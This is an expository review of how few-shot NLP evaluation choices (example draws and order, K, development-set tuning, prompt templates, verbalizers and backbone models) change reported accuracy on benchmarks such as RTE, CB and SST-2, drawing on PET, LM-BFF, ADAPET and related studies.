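Schick and Schütze conclude from their three draws that researchers should compare few-shot methods on the same examples, and they published FewGLUE as a shared set for that purpose. If one team ran PET on FewGLUE and another ran a rival method on the second draw, PET could gain a five-point advantage on RTE from the examples alone.

Gao and colleagues prefer to average over five random draws, arguing that this measures a method more robustly and that using several draws shows how much its score varies. With a single set, a reader can't tell whether a method is better in general or happens to suit those 32 examples. The three PET runs support this view, since comparing PET with GPT-3 on only the second draw would have reversed the result.

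Zheng and colleagues object that using several labelled sets is unrealistic, because anyone who had five sets would pool them and train on all the examples. Their own protocol starts from one set of 64 examples and splits it four times, as someone with only 64 labels could do. But the four training sets overlap, so the variation between them doesn't measure how much the score would change with a different 64 labels.

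The disagreement is partly about purpose, since several draws suit a researcher who wants to rank methods, while repeatedly dividing one set suits a user who wants the best model from the labels at hand. A researcher ranking methods can use both shared data and several draws. Mukherjee and colleagues publish five training sets of each size for every task, so that everyone can use the same five. Each set of 10 examples is contained in a set of 20, which is contained in a set of 30, so any gain from 10 to 30 examples comes from adding data and not from replacing it.

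### The order of the examples

The accuracy of in-context learning also depends on the order of the examples. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled examples from SST-2, a benchmark of positive and negative film reviews. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%, depending on their order. In a prompt with two examples, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

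Zhao and colleagues trace the effect of example choice and order on accuracy to two biases. The model tends to repeat the answer that occurs most often in the prompt and the answers nearest its end. When three positive reviews came before one negative review in the prompt, the model called nearly 90% of the test items negative.

They correct for this by giving the model a meaningless test item, such as "N/A", and dividing each class's probability by the probability that class received for the meaningless item. For the largest GPT-3 with four CB examples, the correction raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 60.7% and cut the standard deviation from 19.4 points to 6.7. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried it on GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. Accuracy rose again, but it still varied widely with the order of the examples.

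Lu and colleagues also tested whether an order that works well for one model works well for another, using all 24 orders of four SST-2 examples. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Between GPT-3's 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions, the rankings of the 24 orders had a correlation of 0.05. Comparing two models on one shared prompt may therefore favour one of them. Using more examples did not remove the sensitivity to order, and sometimes the spread between orders grew.

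The same model can get very different published scores even with the same number of labelled examples. With four examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 58.7% on RTE and 45.2% on CB in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but 70.8% and 75.1% in tests by Lu and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues averaged over five example sets, each in one arbitrary order, and did not balance the classes. Lu and colleagues averaged over 12 orders of each of two sets. The prompt wording probably differed too. A reader told only "GPT-3, four-shot, CB" could not explain the 30-point gap.

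### Choosing K for each task

Researchers using in-context learning must also choose how many examples to put in the prompt. GPT-3's developers used 32 for every SuperGLUE task, 70 for a story-completion benchmark and 100 for word puzzles. Where a benchmark had separate public development and test sets, they tried several numbers of examples on the development set and used the best one on the test set. More examples usually worked better, but not always.

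Accuracy can rise or fall as examples are added. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the largest GPT-3 averaged 57.8% on RTE with no examples, 62.9% with one, 58.7% with four and 66.2% with eight. On DBPedia, a topic-sorting task with 14 classes, the 2.7-billion-parameter version fell from 36.0% to 25.9% when they added one example, because it often repeated that example's class. A paper that reports results for the best *K* on each task will therefore tend to report higher accuracy than one that fixes *K* in advance.

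A model's maximum input length also limits how many examples fit in a prompt. ALBERT, the model behind PET, can process at most 512 tokens at a time, too few for 32 examples, so Schick and Schütze used XLNet to compare fine-tuning with in-context learning. Thirty-two of their MultiRC examples would take up more than 10,000 tokens, about five times GPT-3's limit, so it is unclear how the 32 examples reported for GPT-3 on that task fitted into its prompt.

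### What newer models show

The order and choice of examples still affect scores in newer models, but the effects look smaller. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5, on topic sorting, general knowledge and mathematics. For each task they took ten sets of examples and ten orders and scored every combination on 500 test items. Scores had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten orders would score about six points above the worst.

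Some of the drop since 2021 may come from Li and colleagues' use of different tasks and longer prompts, with 8 to 28 examples. Smaller models varied slightly more than larger ones. Contrary to the general pattern, order affected GPT-5 nano more (2.3 points) than the choice of examples did (2.0). Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model.

They also included examples in every prompt, so their results can't show whether the examples helped. Current models may not need examples on the old benchmarks. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, Qwen3.8-27B reached 91.3% on RTE without any.

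Li and colleagues also searched for good orders by testing up to 128 of them on a labelled development set. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the best order's accuracy. An order that worked well on one mathematics benchmark did no better than a random one on another, so each task needs its own search. Using more than about 250 development examples added little benefit. An eight-shot prompt with an order chosen this way therefore uses about 258 labelled examples.

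## How prompts and training settings are chosen

Researchers make most of their other choices the way Li and colleagues chose the order of examples. They try several templates, learning rates or stopping points on labelled examples and keep whichever scores best. This is model selection, and the labels used for it affect the final score but aren't counted in the number of shots. Two papers can both report 32-shot accuracy on RTE even though one team used 32 labels in total and the other also tuned its method on all 277 development items.

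### Three kinds of few-shot learning

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) separates three settings that papers had all called few-shot learning. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, researchers develop a method on many other tasks and then give it a few examples of a new one. In tuned few-shot learning, the method trains on a few examples of the target task, but researchers choose its prompt and settings on a large validation set (also called a development set) from the same task. In true few-shot learning, the few examples are the only labeled data available for training and for every choice of prompt or settings.

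Perez and colleagues put GPT-3 in the tuned group because Brown and colleagues tried different prompt phrasings and numbers of examples to raise its validation accuracy.

The settings differ in how well researchers can estimate one quantity. Let *A* be a complete learning algorithm, including the model, the prompt and the training settings. The aim is to find the *A* with the lowest expected loss on new examples:

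EL(*A*) = E[loss(*A* trained on *D*train; *D*val)]

Here *D*train is a training set, *D*val is a set of unseen examples, and E is the average over possible draws of both and over random factors such as the order of the training examples. Researchers can measure this average almost directly with a large validation set, but in the true few-shot setting they have to estimate it from *D*train alone.

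Perez and colleagues argue that tuned few-shot learning loses its practical advantage, since anyone with a large validation set could train on it. They want researchers to compare such methods with ordinary supervised training on the same total number of labels. Few-shot methods can look much worse in that comparison. Gao and colleagues found that their method LM-BFF beats ordinary fine-tuning on the inference benchmark SNLI when both have few examples, but that the two converge at around 256 examples per class, or 768 in all. A method that trains on 48 examples and tunes on several hundred more already uses close to that many labels.

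### Choosing with only the few-shot examples

Perez and colleagues tested two standard ways of choosing an algorithm without extra labels. Both divide the training examples into *F* equal parts, called folds.

Cross-validation holds out each fold in turn, trains on all the others and averages the losses:

CV(*A*) = (1/*F*) × Σ loss(*A* trained on all folds except *f*; fold *f*)

The sum runs over *f* = 1 to *F*. With 32 examples in eight folds, the researcher trains eight models on 28 examples each and tests each model on the remaining four.

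Minimum description length (MDL) goes through the folds in order and predicts each one from those before it:

MDL(*A*) = (1/*F*) × Σ loss(*A* trained on folds 1 to *f* − 1; fold *f*)

Minimum description length gets its name from data compression. The loss on an example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and this is also the length of the shortest code for that label. An algorithm that compresses the labels well has probably found a pattern that also holds for new examples. Perez and colleagues also used this loss for cross-validation, because accuracy on five examples can take only six values, so many prompts would tie.

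The first experiment in "True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" used cross-validation and minimum description length to choose prompts for in-context learning. It tested them on LAMA, a benchmark in which a model completes factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was". LAMA covers 41 relations, and each had about 12 candidate prompts. Nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, received five examples per relation.

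The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones and closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. In about 27% of cases, selection lowered accuracy by about 13% compared with the average prompt. Using up to 40 examples brought no consistent improvement for models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

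The same problem appeared on the benchmarks commonly used in this literature, where there were far fewer prompts to choose from. On CB, using cross-validation to choose among three prompts had a 20% chance of lowering the largest GPT-3's accuracy by 15%.

### ADAPET with and without validation labels

Perez and colleagues also tested training settings, using ADAPET, a method that extends PET by training the model to fill in randomly hidden words of the input. ADAPET's developers had chosen its prompt, stopping point and other settings by validation accuracy, and they measured its average SuperGLUE score of 77.3 on the same validation items. At the time, ADAPET was the highest-scoring few-shot method on SuperGLUE.

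Perez and colleagues tried four values each for the number of training steps and the share of words to hide, which gives 16 combinations. They used 32 training examples and repeated everything on four different training sets.

| How the researcher picks among the 16 combinations | RTE accuracy | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the validation set | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| Random choice (mean of all 16) | 70.8 | 73.9 |
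| Minimum description length | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 68.7 | 73.0 |
| Worst on the validation set | 63.2 | 69.4 |

Choosing the best combination almost exactly reproduces the published average. Choosing by cross-validation gives an average 4.2 points lower, slightly worse than choosing at random. Each fold holds only four examples, so a combination that gets one of them badly wrong can rank below a worse one.

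ADAPET's reported score of 77.3 ranks above iPET (76.8), PET (74.1) and GPT-3 (73.2). When Perez and colleagues re-selected its settings, its score fell to 73.0, below all three. They take this as a sign that tuning on validation examples can give a false appearance of progress. The new ranking isn't fair either, though, because they re-selected settings only for ADAPET and copied the other three scores from earlier papers.

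In a preliminary test on some of the SuperGLUE tasks, cross-validation needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 labelled examples to choose better-than-average settings. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, it did no better than average even with 9,000. Perez and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that they retrain the model after choosing the settings, since two training runs with identical settings can produce quite different models.

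### The size of the development set

Gao and colleagues chose a middle course, with a development set the same size as the training set (32 examples on RTE). For each draw of the data, they tried three learning rates and three batch sizes (the number of examples processed per update), and they tested each model every 100 steps up to 1,000. They then used the 32 development examples to choose among the resulting 90 candidate models. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, its measured accuracy on 32 examples has a standard error of about 7.7 points, so which model scores highest depends partly on chance.

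To see how much the size of the development set matters, they also ran prompt-based fine-tuning without one and with one ten times larger than the training set. The run without a development set used the fixed settings from PET. Results on MRPC, a benchmark in which a system judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, are F1 scores instead of accuracy.

| Benchmark | No development set | Same size as training set | Ten times larger |
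|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 92.1 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| SNLI (accuracy) | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.7 |
| TREC (accuracy) | 84.8 | 84.8 | 89.3 |
| MRPC (F1) | 70.2 | 74.5 | 80.9 |

Every column uses the same number of training examples (32 on MRPC), but the MRPC score in the last column also depends on 320 development labels. A reader who saw only "*K* = 16" would attribute the whole 10.7-point gain to something other than those labels.

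The size of the development set can also change which method scores higher. On MRPC, ordinary fine-tuning beat prompt-based fine-tuning by 77.8 to 70.2 F1 without a development set, but prompt-based fine-tuning won by 80.9 to 79.6 with the largest one. All four scores are below the 81.2 that a program gets by calling every pair a paraphrase.

Choosing settings on a small development set doesn't always improve accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly lower on SNLI and MRPC with settings chosen on an equal-sized development set than with PET's fixed settings.

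### Settings inherited from earlier work

Some researchers avoid a development set by fixing the settings in advance, as Schick and Schütze did with PET.

Other researchers doubt that such settings are chosen without labeled data. Zheng and colleagues point out that the "practical considerations" behind fixed settings draw on test results from previous evaluations. Perez and colleagues add that researchers probably used validation examples to design these elaborate algorithms. For example, Schick and Schütze chose ALBERT as PET's backbone because it was the best gap-filling model on SuperGLUE when trained on the full training sets, so thousands of SuperGLUE labels influenced a 32-shot score.

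LM-BFF has a milder form of the same problem. Gao and colleagues developed it mainly on SST-2 and SNLI and used those two datasets to pick their candidate learning rates and batch sizes. They describe the procedure as close to true few-shot for their other benchmarks. But MNLI and RTE are inference tasks like SNLI, and they used the same hand-written template for all three.

Inherited settings can also lower a method's accuracy. Zheng and colleagues applied PET's ALBERT settings to a different backbone, DeBERTa, and accuracy on RTE averaged 67.4% over five templates. Adjusting the learning rate and other settings by hand raised it to 70.4%. A paper that tunes a new method for its backbone but runs an old method on its original settings can therefore give the new method an advantage of a few points.

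### Splitting one small set several times

Zheng and colleagues accept that selection needs labels, and they count them. Their Multi-Splits procedure starts from 64 labelled examples and works as follows:

1. Divide the 64 examples at random into 32 for training and 32 for development, and do this four times.
2. For every combination of settings, train one model on each of the four training halves, score it on the matching development half and average the four scores. On RTE there are 48 combinations (six templates, two learning rates, two training lengths and two checking intervals), so this takes 192 training runs.
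3. Keep the combination with the highest average.
4. To evaluate the method, run the four models trained with that combination on the test set and report the mean and standard deviation. To get the best model for practical use, retrain with those settings on all 64 examples.

They compared this with five other ways of dividing the 64 examples, using PET on DeBERTa and averaging over seven SuperGLUE tasks. Besides the test score, they measured the rank correlation between development and test scores across the combinations of settings. A correlation of 1 means that the development and test scores rank the combinations in the same order, and 0 means that the development scores don't help predict the test ranking.

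| Strategy | How it divides the 64 examples | Test score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | four random halvings | 79.0 | 0.72 |
| Cross-validation | trains on 48, holds out each 16 in turn | 78.7 | 0.44 |
| Bagging | draws training examples with repeats and develops on those not drawn | 77.6 | 0.67 |
| MDL | trains on half plus earlier folds, tests on the next 8 | 77.0 | 0.37 |
| Random sampling | draws the two sets separately, so they can overlap | 76.9 | 0.61 |
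| Model-informed | uses BERT to form two dissimilar groups | 75.4 | 0.57 |

Cross-validation trains on more data than Multi-Splits, yet its test score is no higher. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is choosing the right model, and that 16 held-out examples are too few for this. Results for leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out only one example at a time, support their conclusion. It scored 63.9% on RTE, against 79.4% for Multi-Splits, and its correlation there was −0.51. Perez and colleagues used leave-one-out for their prompt experiments, which may partly explain their poor results, although their models learned in context rather than by training.

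The evidence for Multi-Splits is stronger on correlation than on test score. With 64 labels, its test score was 0.3 points higher than cross-validation's, while the standard deviation across the four runs was 0.8 to 4.9 points on single tasks. With 32 labels, cross-validation had the higher test score (74.6 against 73.6), but Multi-Splits still had the higher correlation (0.57 against 0.31).

The choice of strategy matters a good deal on a single task. On RTE, the six test scores range from 77.4% to 83.9%, although the method, backbone and 64 labels are the same for all six.

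### How much the wording changes accuracy

The template usually affects the score more than any other setting. When Zheng and colleagues varied one factor at a time on RTE, the standard deviation of the test score was 10.0 points for the template, 1.9 for the order of the training examples and 0.7 for the learning rate.

Gao and colleagues show the effect of small changes in wording by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on SNLI with 16 examples per class and varying the template and the verbalizer. The brackets in the last column give standard deviations over five draws of the data.

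| Template | Words for entailment, neutral, contradiction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| premise ? (gap) , hypothesis | Yes, Maybe, No | 77.2 (3.7) |
| premise . (gap) , hypothesis | Yes, Maybe, No | 76.2 (3.3) |
| premise ? (gap) hypothesis | Yes, Maybe, No | 74.9 (3.0) |
| premise hypothesis (gap) | Yes, Maybe, No | 65.8 (2.4) |
| hypothesis ? (gap) , premise | Yes, Maybe, No | 62.9 (4.1) |
| premise ? (gap) , hypothesis | Maybe, No, Yes | 60.6 (4.8) |

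Dropping a comma lowers accuracy by 2.3 points. Putting the gap at the end, where a model that only predicts the next word needs it, lowers accuracy by 11.4 points. The top and bottom rows use the same template and differ only in which word stands for which class, yet their scores are 16.6 points apart. Even the worst row scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 48.4%.

Some of these results fit common sense, since "Yes" suits entailment better than "Maybe", but others don't. On SST-2, using "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative gave 91.5%, only 1.2 points less than "great" and "terrible", while swapping "cat" and "dog" gave 86.2%. When Gao and colleagues used a program to search for SNLI words, one of its top suggestions for entailment was "Hi".

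Webson and Pavlick tested whether a prompt's meaning matters, using more than 30 hand-written RTE templates. Some explained the task, and others put an irrelevant sentence, such as one about soup stock, between the premise and the hypothesis. Models trained with irrelevant templates learned just as fast as those trained with proper instructions. The choice of verbalizer words mattered much more. A researcher therefore can't identify the best prompt by reading the candidates and has to test them on labeled examples.

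The best wording for one task can be poor for another. On RTE, PET scored two points higher with GPT-3's template than with Schick and Schütze's own templates. But on the reading task MultiRC, it got every answer to a question right only 25.4% of the time with GPT-3's template, against 37.9% with theirs. Averaged over RTE, CB and MultiRC, PET scored 66.6 with their templates, 63.1 with GPT-3's and 68.3 with both combined. A paper that reported only RTE would have ranked GPT-3's template above theirs.

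### Whether the best template carries over to another model

*Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) tested whether good templates for in-context learning work equally well everywhere, which would let researchers find them once and share them. The study covered 21 models of up to 70 billion parameters and four classification benchmarks, including SST-2 and TREC. Its templates varied the words around the input, the words around the answer and the line breaks between them, which made 216 possible formats for SST-2.

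One study ranked 30 random templates for each model and took the top ten. It then compared each pair of models by dividing the number of templates in both top tens by the number in at least one. Identical lists score 1, and two random lists would score about 0.2. Few pairs scored above 0.5, which requires sharing about seven of the ten templates, and pairs from the same family often scored no higher.

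The best templates also changed when the researchers added examples to the prompt or computed label probabilities differently. Using the same template for every model can therefore favour one model over another, as can using the same order of examples. Copying the template from an earlier paper doesn't avoid this.

Perez and colleagues found that prompts transferred between models somewhat better on LAMA than in *Mind Your Format*. The LAMA prompts with the best test accuracy for one GPT model worked reasonably well for others of similar size. The results may differ because the LAMA prompts were different phrasings of a question, some of them plainly bad, while the templates in *Mind Your Format* differed mostly in formatting.

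### Best prompt, mean, median or ensemble

A researcher who has tried several prompts has to choose which score to report. In Zheng and colleagues' RTE results for PET on DeBERTa with inherited settings, the five templates scored 61.1%, 63.1%, 63.1%, 69.3% and 80.3%. The reported accuracy could therefore be 80.3% (the best), 67.4% (the mean) or 63.1% (the median).

The best score shows what the method can do for someone who already knows the right prompt, and it is inflated if the researcher found that prompt by testing on the scored items. The mean estimates the score for a prompt picked at random. The median describes a typical prompt, and it is so low here because it doesn't reflect how good the exceptional prompt is. Webson and Pavlick's 70.2% for RTE is a median over prompts and seeds, and their mean was 69.3%.

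An ensemble runs the model with several prompts and combines the predictions, so it is a different system from a model run with one prompt. PET does this and gives more weight to templates that do well on the training examples before any training. Voronov and colleagues averaged class probabilities over five templates, which takes five runs for every answer. With two examples in the prompt, this raised the accuracy of Falcon 40B, an open model, on SST-2 from a mean of 79% for single templates to 93%, and reduced the standard deviation from 17 points to 1.

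An ensemble of templates loses its advantage when one template is far better than the rest. When Zheng and colleagues ran iPET on RTE with all the templates, it reached 71.5% in its last generation. With only the best template, it reached 83.1%. However, choosing the best template requires labels, and an ensemble avoids the need to choose.

### Prompt sensitivity in newer models

Prompt wording still had large effects on models trained to follow instructions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45.5 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model that scored 9.4% with its worst prompt.

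## The pre-trained model underneath

Two papers can use the same benchmark, examples and template but different pre-trained models. These models differ in size, training text, how much text they can take in at once, and whether they process it in one direction or both. Some have also already been trained on similar tasks. Switching models usually changes several of these factors at once, and the effect on accuracy is often larger than the gap between two methods.

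### The same method on different backbones

Schick and Schütze ran PET on three pre-trained models with the same 32 training examples per task. They left out the final classifier, which needs unlabelled data, because there was no established way to add one to GPT-2.

| Backbone | Parameters | Reads | CB accuracy | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 223 million | both directions | 87.5 | 74.7 |
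| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | both directions | 85.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | left to right | 73.2 | 47.7 |

On RTE, the best and worst pre-trained models score 27 points apart, while the published scores of GPT-3, PET and the two versions of LM-BFF span only 4.8 points. GPT-2 scores below 52.7%, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

ALBERT has the fewest parameters and the highest scores. It uses the same weights in every layer, so its parameter count understates how much computation each answer takes.

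Part of the 11.9-point difference between ALBERT and RoBERTa could come from the template. GPT-2, like GPT-3, needs the gap at the end of the prompt, so Schick and Schütze used GPT-3's template for all three models on CB and RTE. ALBERT did better on RTE with that template than with their own templates. The template may not have suited RoBERTa, which lost 11.4 points on SNLI when Gao and colleagues moved the gap to the end.

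Gao and colleagues compared two backbones that are much more alike, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. The two have nearly the same architecture, but RoBERTa's developers trained it for longer on about ten times as much text. With 16 examples per class and the same hand-written template, prompt-based fine-tuning reached 59.2% accuracy on SNLI with BERT and 77.2% with RoBERTa.

### Size, reading direction and context length

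Larger models usually do better at in-context learning, but the improvement can be uneven. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and gave each one 32 examples per prompt. On RTE, the six smallest, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, all scored between 46.9% and 56.3%, close to chance. The 13-billion version reached 60.6% and the 175-billion version 72.9%. On CB, the 1.3-billion version scored 69.6%, higher than the 13-billion version's 66.1%. A score labelled only "GPT-3" is therefore hard to interpret on these tasks without the model's size.

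Reading direction matters for inference tasks because they involve comparing two texts. A gap-filling (masked) model such as RoBERTa processes the premise and hypothesis together, so its representation of each can depend on the other. A left-to-right model that gets the premise first represents it without having seen the hypothesis.

Samuel compared the masked model DeBERTa, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with a similarly sized version of GPT-3, which has 1.3 billion, using GPT-3's prompts for both.

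| Examples in the prompt | CB, GPT-3 | CB, DeBERTa | RTE, GPT-3 | RTE, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 66.1 | 56.0 | 64.3 |
| One | 48.2 | 76.1 | 49.5 | 64.1 |
| Several | 69.6 | 75.0 | 50.9 | 62.2 |

DeBERTa is more accurate than GPT-3 throughout, but its lead on CB shrinks from 46.5 points to 5.4 as examples are added to the prompt. The examples raise GPT-3's accuracy on CB by 50 points and DeBERTa's by about nine, so the measured benefit of examples depends on which model is tested.

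These results don't isolate the effect of reading direction either. DeBERTa learned from 78 gigabytes of fairly clean text, far less than GPT-3, but its training took more than three times as much computation. GPT-3 was also much better on tasks that need stored knowledge, scoring 32.1% to DeBERTa's 17.9% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

Studies from 2025 control these differences better. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced pairs of models, one masked and one left-to-right, trained with the same recipe. The masked models were better at classification and the left-to-right ones at generating text, and further training with the opposite objective did not easily remove the difference. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) matched architecture, size and amount of data, and also concluded that training in both directions remains essential for tasks such as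 classification. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) started from Gemma 2, a Google model pre-trained entirely left to right, and found that letting it read in both directions during fine-tuning raised its scores on most GLUE tasks.

Backbones also differ in context length, the amount of text they can process at once. ALBERT's is too short for prompts with 32 solved examples, but some models can handle longer texts than they saw in pre-training. Samuel hid a six-digit number in long collections of essays and asked models to find it. DeBERTa, pre-trained on at most 512 tokens at a time, could find the number in much longer texts because it tracks the distance between words instead of their absolute positions. OPT, an open replication of GPT-3 that uses absolute positions, failed soon after the text exceeded its training length.

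### A method's lead can depend on the backbone

If changing the backbone added the same number of points to every method, rankings would carry over from one model to another. To check this, let *A*(*m*, *b*) be the accuracy of method *m* on backbone *b*. The lead of method *m* over method *n* on that backbone is

Δ(*b*) = *A*(*m*, *b*) − *A*(*n*, *b*).

A ranking of two methods carries over from one pre-trained model to another only if the same method is more accurate on both. Even then, the accuracy gap can change a lot, as it does in Gao and colleagues' results for ordinary and prompt-based fine-tuning.

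| Benchmark | BERT-large, ordinary | BERT-large, prompt-based | RoBERTa-large, ordinary | RoBERTa-large, prompt-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 79.5 | 85.6 | 81.4 | 92.7 |
| SNLI (accuracy) | 51.4 | 59.2 | 48.4 | 77.2 |
| TREC (accuracy) | 80.3 | 79.0 | 88.8 | 84.8 |
| MRPC (F1) | 74.4 | 66.8 | 76.6 | 74.5 |

On SNLI, prompting scores 7.8 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning with BERT and 28.8 points higher with RoBERTa. RoBERTa scores higher than BERT with prompting but three points lower with ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers who tested only ordinary fine-tuning on SNLI could have chosen BERT as the stronger model.

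Some pre-trained models also have settings that others lack. BERT labels each word as belonging to a first or a second text, while RoBERTa doesn't use such labels. When Gao and colleagues added solved examples to BERT's input, there were more than two texts, so they tried three ways of assigning the labels. SNLI accuracy was 50.4%, 58.6% or 61.3% depending on the labeling, compared with 59.2% without the examples, so the examples helped with only one of the three.

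Zheng and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing four prompt-based methods and ordinary fine-tuning on both ALBERT and DeBERTa. Among the prompt-based methods, P-tuning builds on PET by learning continuous vectors as part of the prompt, and FlipDA does so by adding automatically generated training examples. The researchers used 32 training examples in every run and averaged the scores over seven SuperGLUE tasks.

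| Method | Average, ALBERT | Average, DeBERTa | RTE, ALBERT | RTE, DeBERTa | CB, ALBERT | CB, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.7 | 60.1 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| PET | 70.7 | 79.0 | 72.8 | 79.4 | 84.4 | 92.0 |
| P-tuning | 71.8 | 79.5 | 63.3 | 82.2 | 88.4 | 94.2 |
| FlipDA | 72.6 | 80.4 | 70.9 | 80.1 | 83.9 | 95.1 |
| ADAPET | 74.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 89.7 |

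The four prompt-based methods are far ahead of ordinary fine-tuning on both backbones, but their order changes. ADAPET has the best average on ALBERT, 3.7 points above PET. The two are level on DeBERTa, where FlipDA leads. The gap between the best and worst of the four averages shrinks from 3.7 points on ALBERT to 1.4 on DeBERTa.

The changes on single tasks are larger. On RTE, P-tuning gains 19 points from the change of backbone and goes from last of the four to second. That gain is much too large to be chance, since the standard deviations are 3.6 points on ALBERT and 1.2 on DeBERTa. On CB, ADAPET goes from best to worst and FlipDA from worst to best, but some of this reversal may be chance, since the standard deviations there reach six points.

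An added component can help with one pre-trained model and hurt with another. Training PET to predict hidden words in unlabelled text alongside its main task raised its average by 0.6 points on ALBERT but lowered it by 1.9 points on DeBERTa.

Zheng and colleagues investigated why ADAPET's lead disappeared. Across the settings they tried, PET was more likely to produce extremely bad results on RTE and on the question-answering task BoolQ, while ADAPET was steadier but less likely to reach a very high score. They conclude that ADAPET's extra training objective mainly makes results more stable. That advantage barely shows when each method is compared at its best settings.

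Even in this comparison, Zheng and colleagues changed more than the pre-trained model. They froze the bottom third of DeBERTa's layers to save memory and searched lower learning rates for DeBERTa than for ALBERT. Using the same learning rates would not have been fairer, because a rate that suits one model may be wrong for the other.

The choice of pre-trained model also affects how close few-shot learning seems to come to full training. Zheng and colleagues' best combination of methods reached 85.7% on RTE, using DeBERTa. That is 0.9 points below RoBERTa trained on the full training set, but 7.8 points below DeBERTa trained the same way.

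### The cells that two papers leave empty

Most published comparisons cover far fewer combinations of method and backbone than this. PET's main result uses ALBERT and LM-BFF's uses RoBERTa-large, so their two RTE scores cover only two of the four possible combinations.

| Method | ALBERT-xxlarge | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| PET | 69.8 | empty |
| LM-BFF, searched template | empty | 73.9 |

LM-BFF scores 4.1 points higher, but the two results differ in both method and pre-trained model, so we can't separate the effects of the two. The method could account for the whole gap, or a better method could be making up for a worse pre-trained model.

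Each paper includes an extra experiment close to PET on RoBERTa-large, but the results disagree. Schick and Schütze got 62.8% when they switched PET's backbone, using GPT-3's template and one set of 32 examples. Gao and colleagues got 69.2% using PET's own templates with the premise and hypothesis swapped, averaging over five draws of examples and choosing settings on development labels. LM-BFF's lead over PET on RoBERTa is 11.1 points with the first figure and 4.7 points with the second. Neither paper includes results for LM-BFF on ALBERT, so they don't show whether it would still lead there.

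The published scores of PET and GPT-3 also come from different pre-trained models, and this was harder to correct for because Schick and Schütze had no access to GPT-3. Instead, they ran PET and GPT-3's method, in-context learning, on XLNet, which accepts longer inputs than ALBERT. PET scored 60.4% on RTE, 10.9 points above in-context learning's 49.5%, whereas GPT-3 leads PET by 3.1 points in the published results. However, XLNet is much smaller than GPT-3, and in-context learning benefits greatly from size, so this result doesn't show which method would score higher on a very large model.

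### Models that have already trained on similar tasks

Some backbones have had much more relevant training than others. In instruction tuning, developers train a model on many tasks written as prompts with answers, so that it can handle new tasks from a description. If the training tasks include paraphrase detection, the model has already been trained on something close to natural language inference.

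In *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Aly, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared methods on three instruction-tuned backbones: BART0, T0 and Flan-T5. T-Few trains a small number of added parameters on hand-written prompts. Their own method, AuT-Few, works similarly but finds its prompts automatically. SetFit uses no prompts and builds on a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors for comparison. All the methods had 32 examples per class.

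| Method | Backbone | Parameters | RTE | Enron spam | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit | RoBERTa sentence encoder | 330 million | 51.4 | 95.1 | 59.9 |
| T-Few | BART0 | 400 million | 80.4 | 54.3 | 49.8 |
| AuT-Few | BART0 | 400 million | 71.3 | 92.8 | 61.2 |
| T-Few | T0 | 3 billion | 82.5 | 96.5 | 64.5 |
| AuT-Few | T0 | 3 billion | 79.3 | 95.6 | 67.1 |
| AuT-Few | Flan-T5 | 3 billion | 90.1 | 96.1 | not given |

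On RTE, T-Few with BART0 beats SetFit by 29 points, although the two models are similar in size. On Enron, a spam-detection dataset, T-Few loses by 41 points. Earlier training on related tasks probably explains much of the lead on RTE, since T0 scored 65.6% there without any labelled examples. AuT-Few's average lead over T-Few also depends on the pre-trained model, at 11.4 points with BART0 and 2.6 with T0.

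Flan-T5 scored 90.1% on RTE after training on that benchmark, which its developers had included in its instruction-tuning data. Aly and colleagues print such scores in grey and give Flan-T5 no average, but anyone who copies only the number into a new table leaves out that marking.

Flan-T5's gains over T0 mostly fit this explanation. With AuT-Few, Flan-T5 scored 19.3 points higher on the first round of ANLI, a difficult inference benchmark that was in Flan-T5's training data, but only 0.5 points higher on Enron. CB doesn't fit, because Flan-T5 scored 2.6 points lower there. Some of the gains could also come from Flan-T5 being a better model.

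Models with similar names can also differ in which tasks they were trained on. When Aly and colleagues tested T0++, a larger variant of T0 with 11 billion parameters, they left two more SuperGLUE tasks out of the average because the model had been trained on them.

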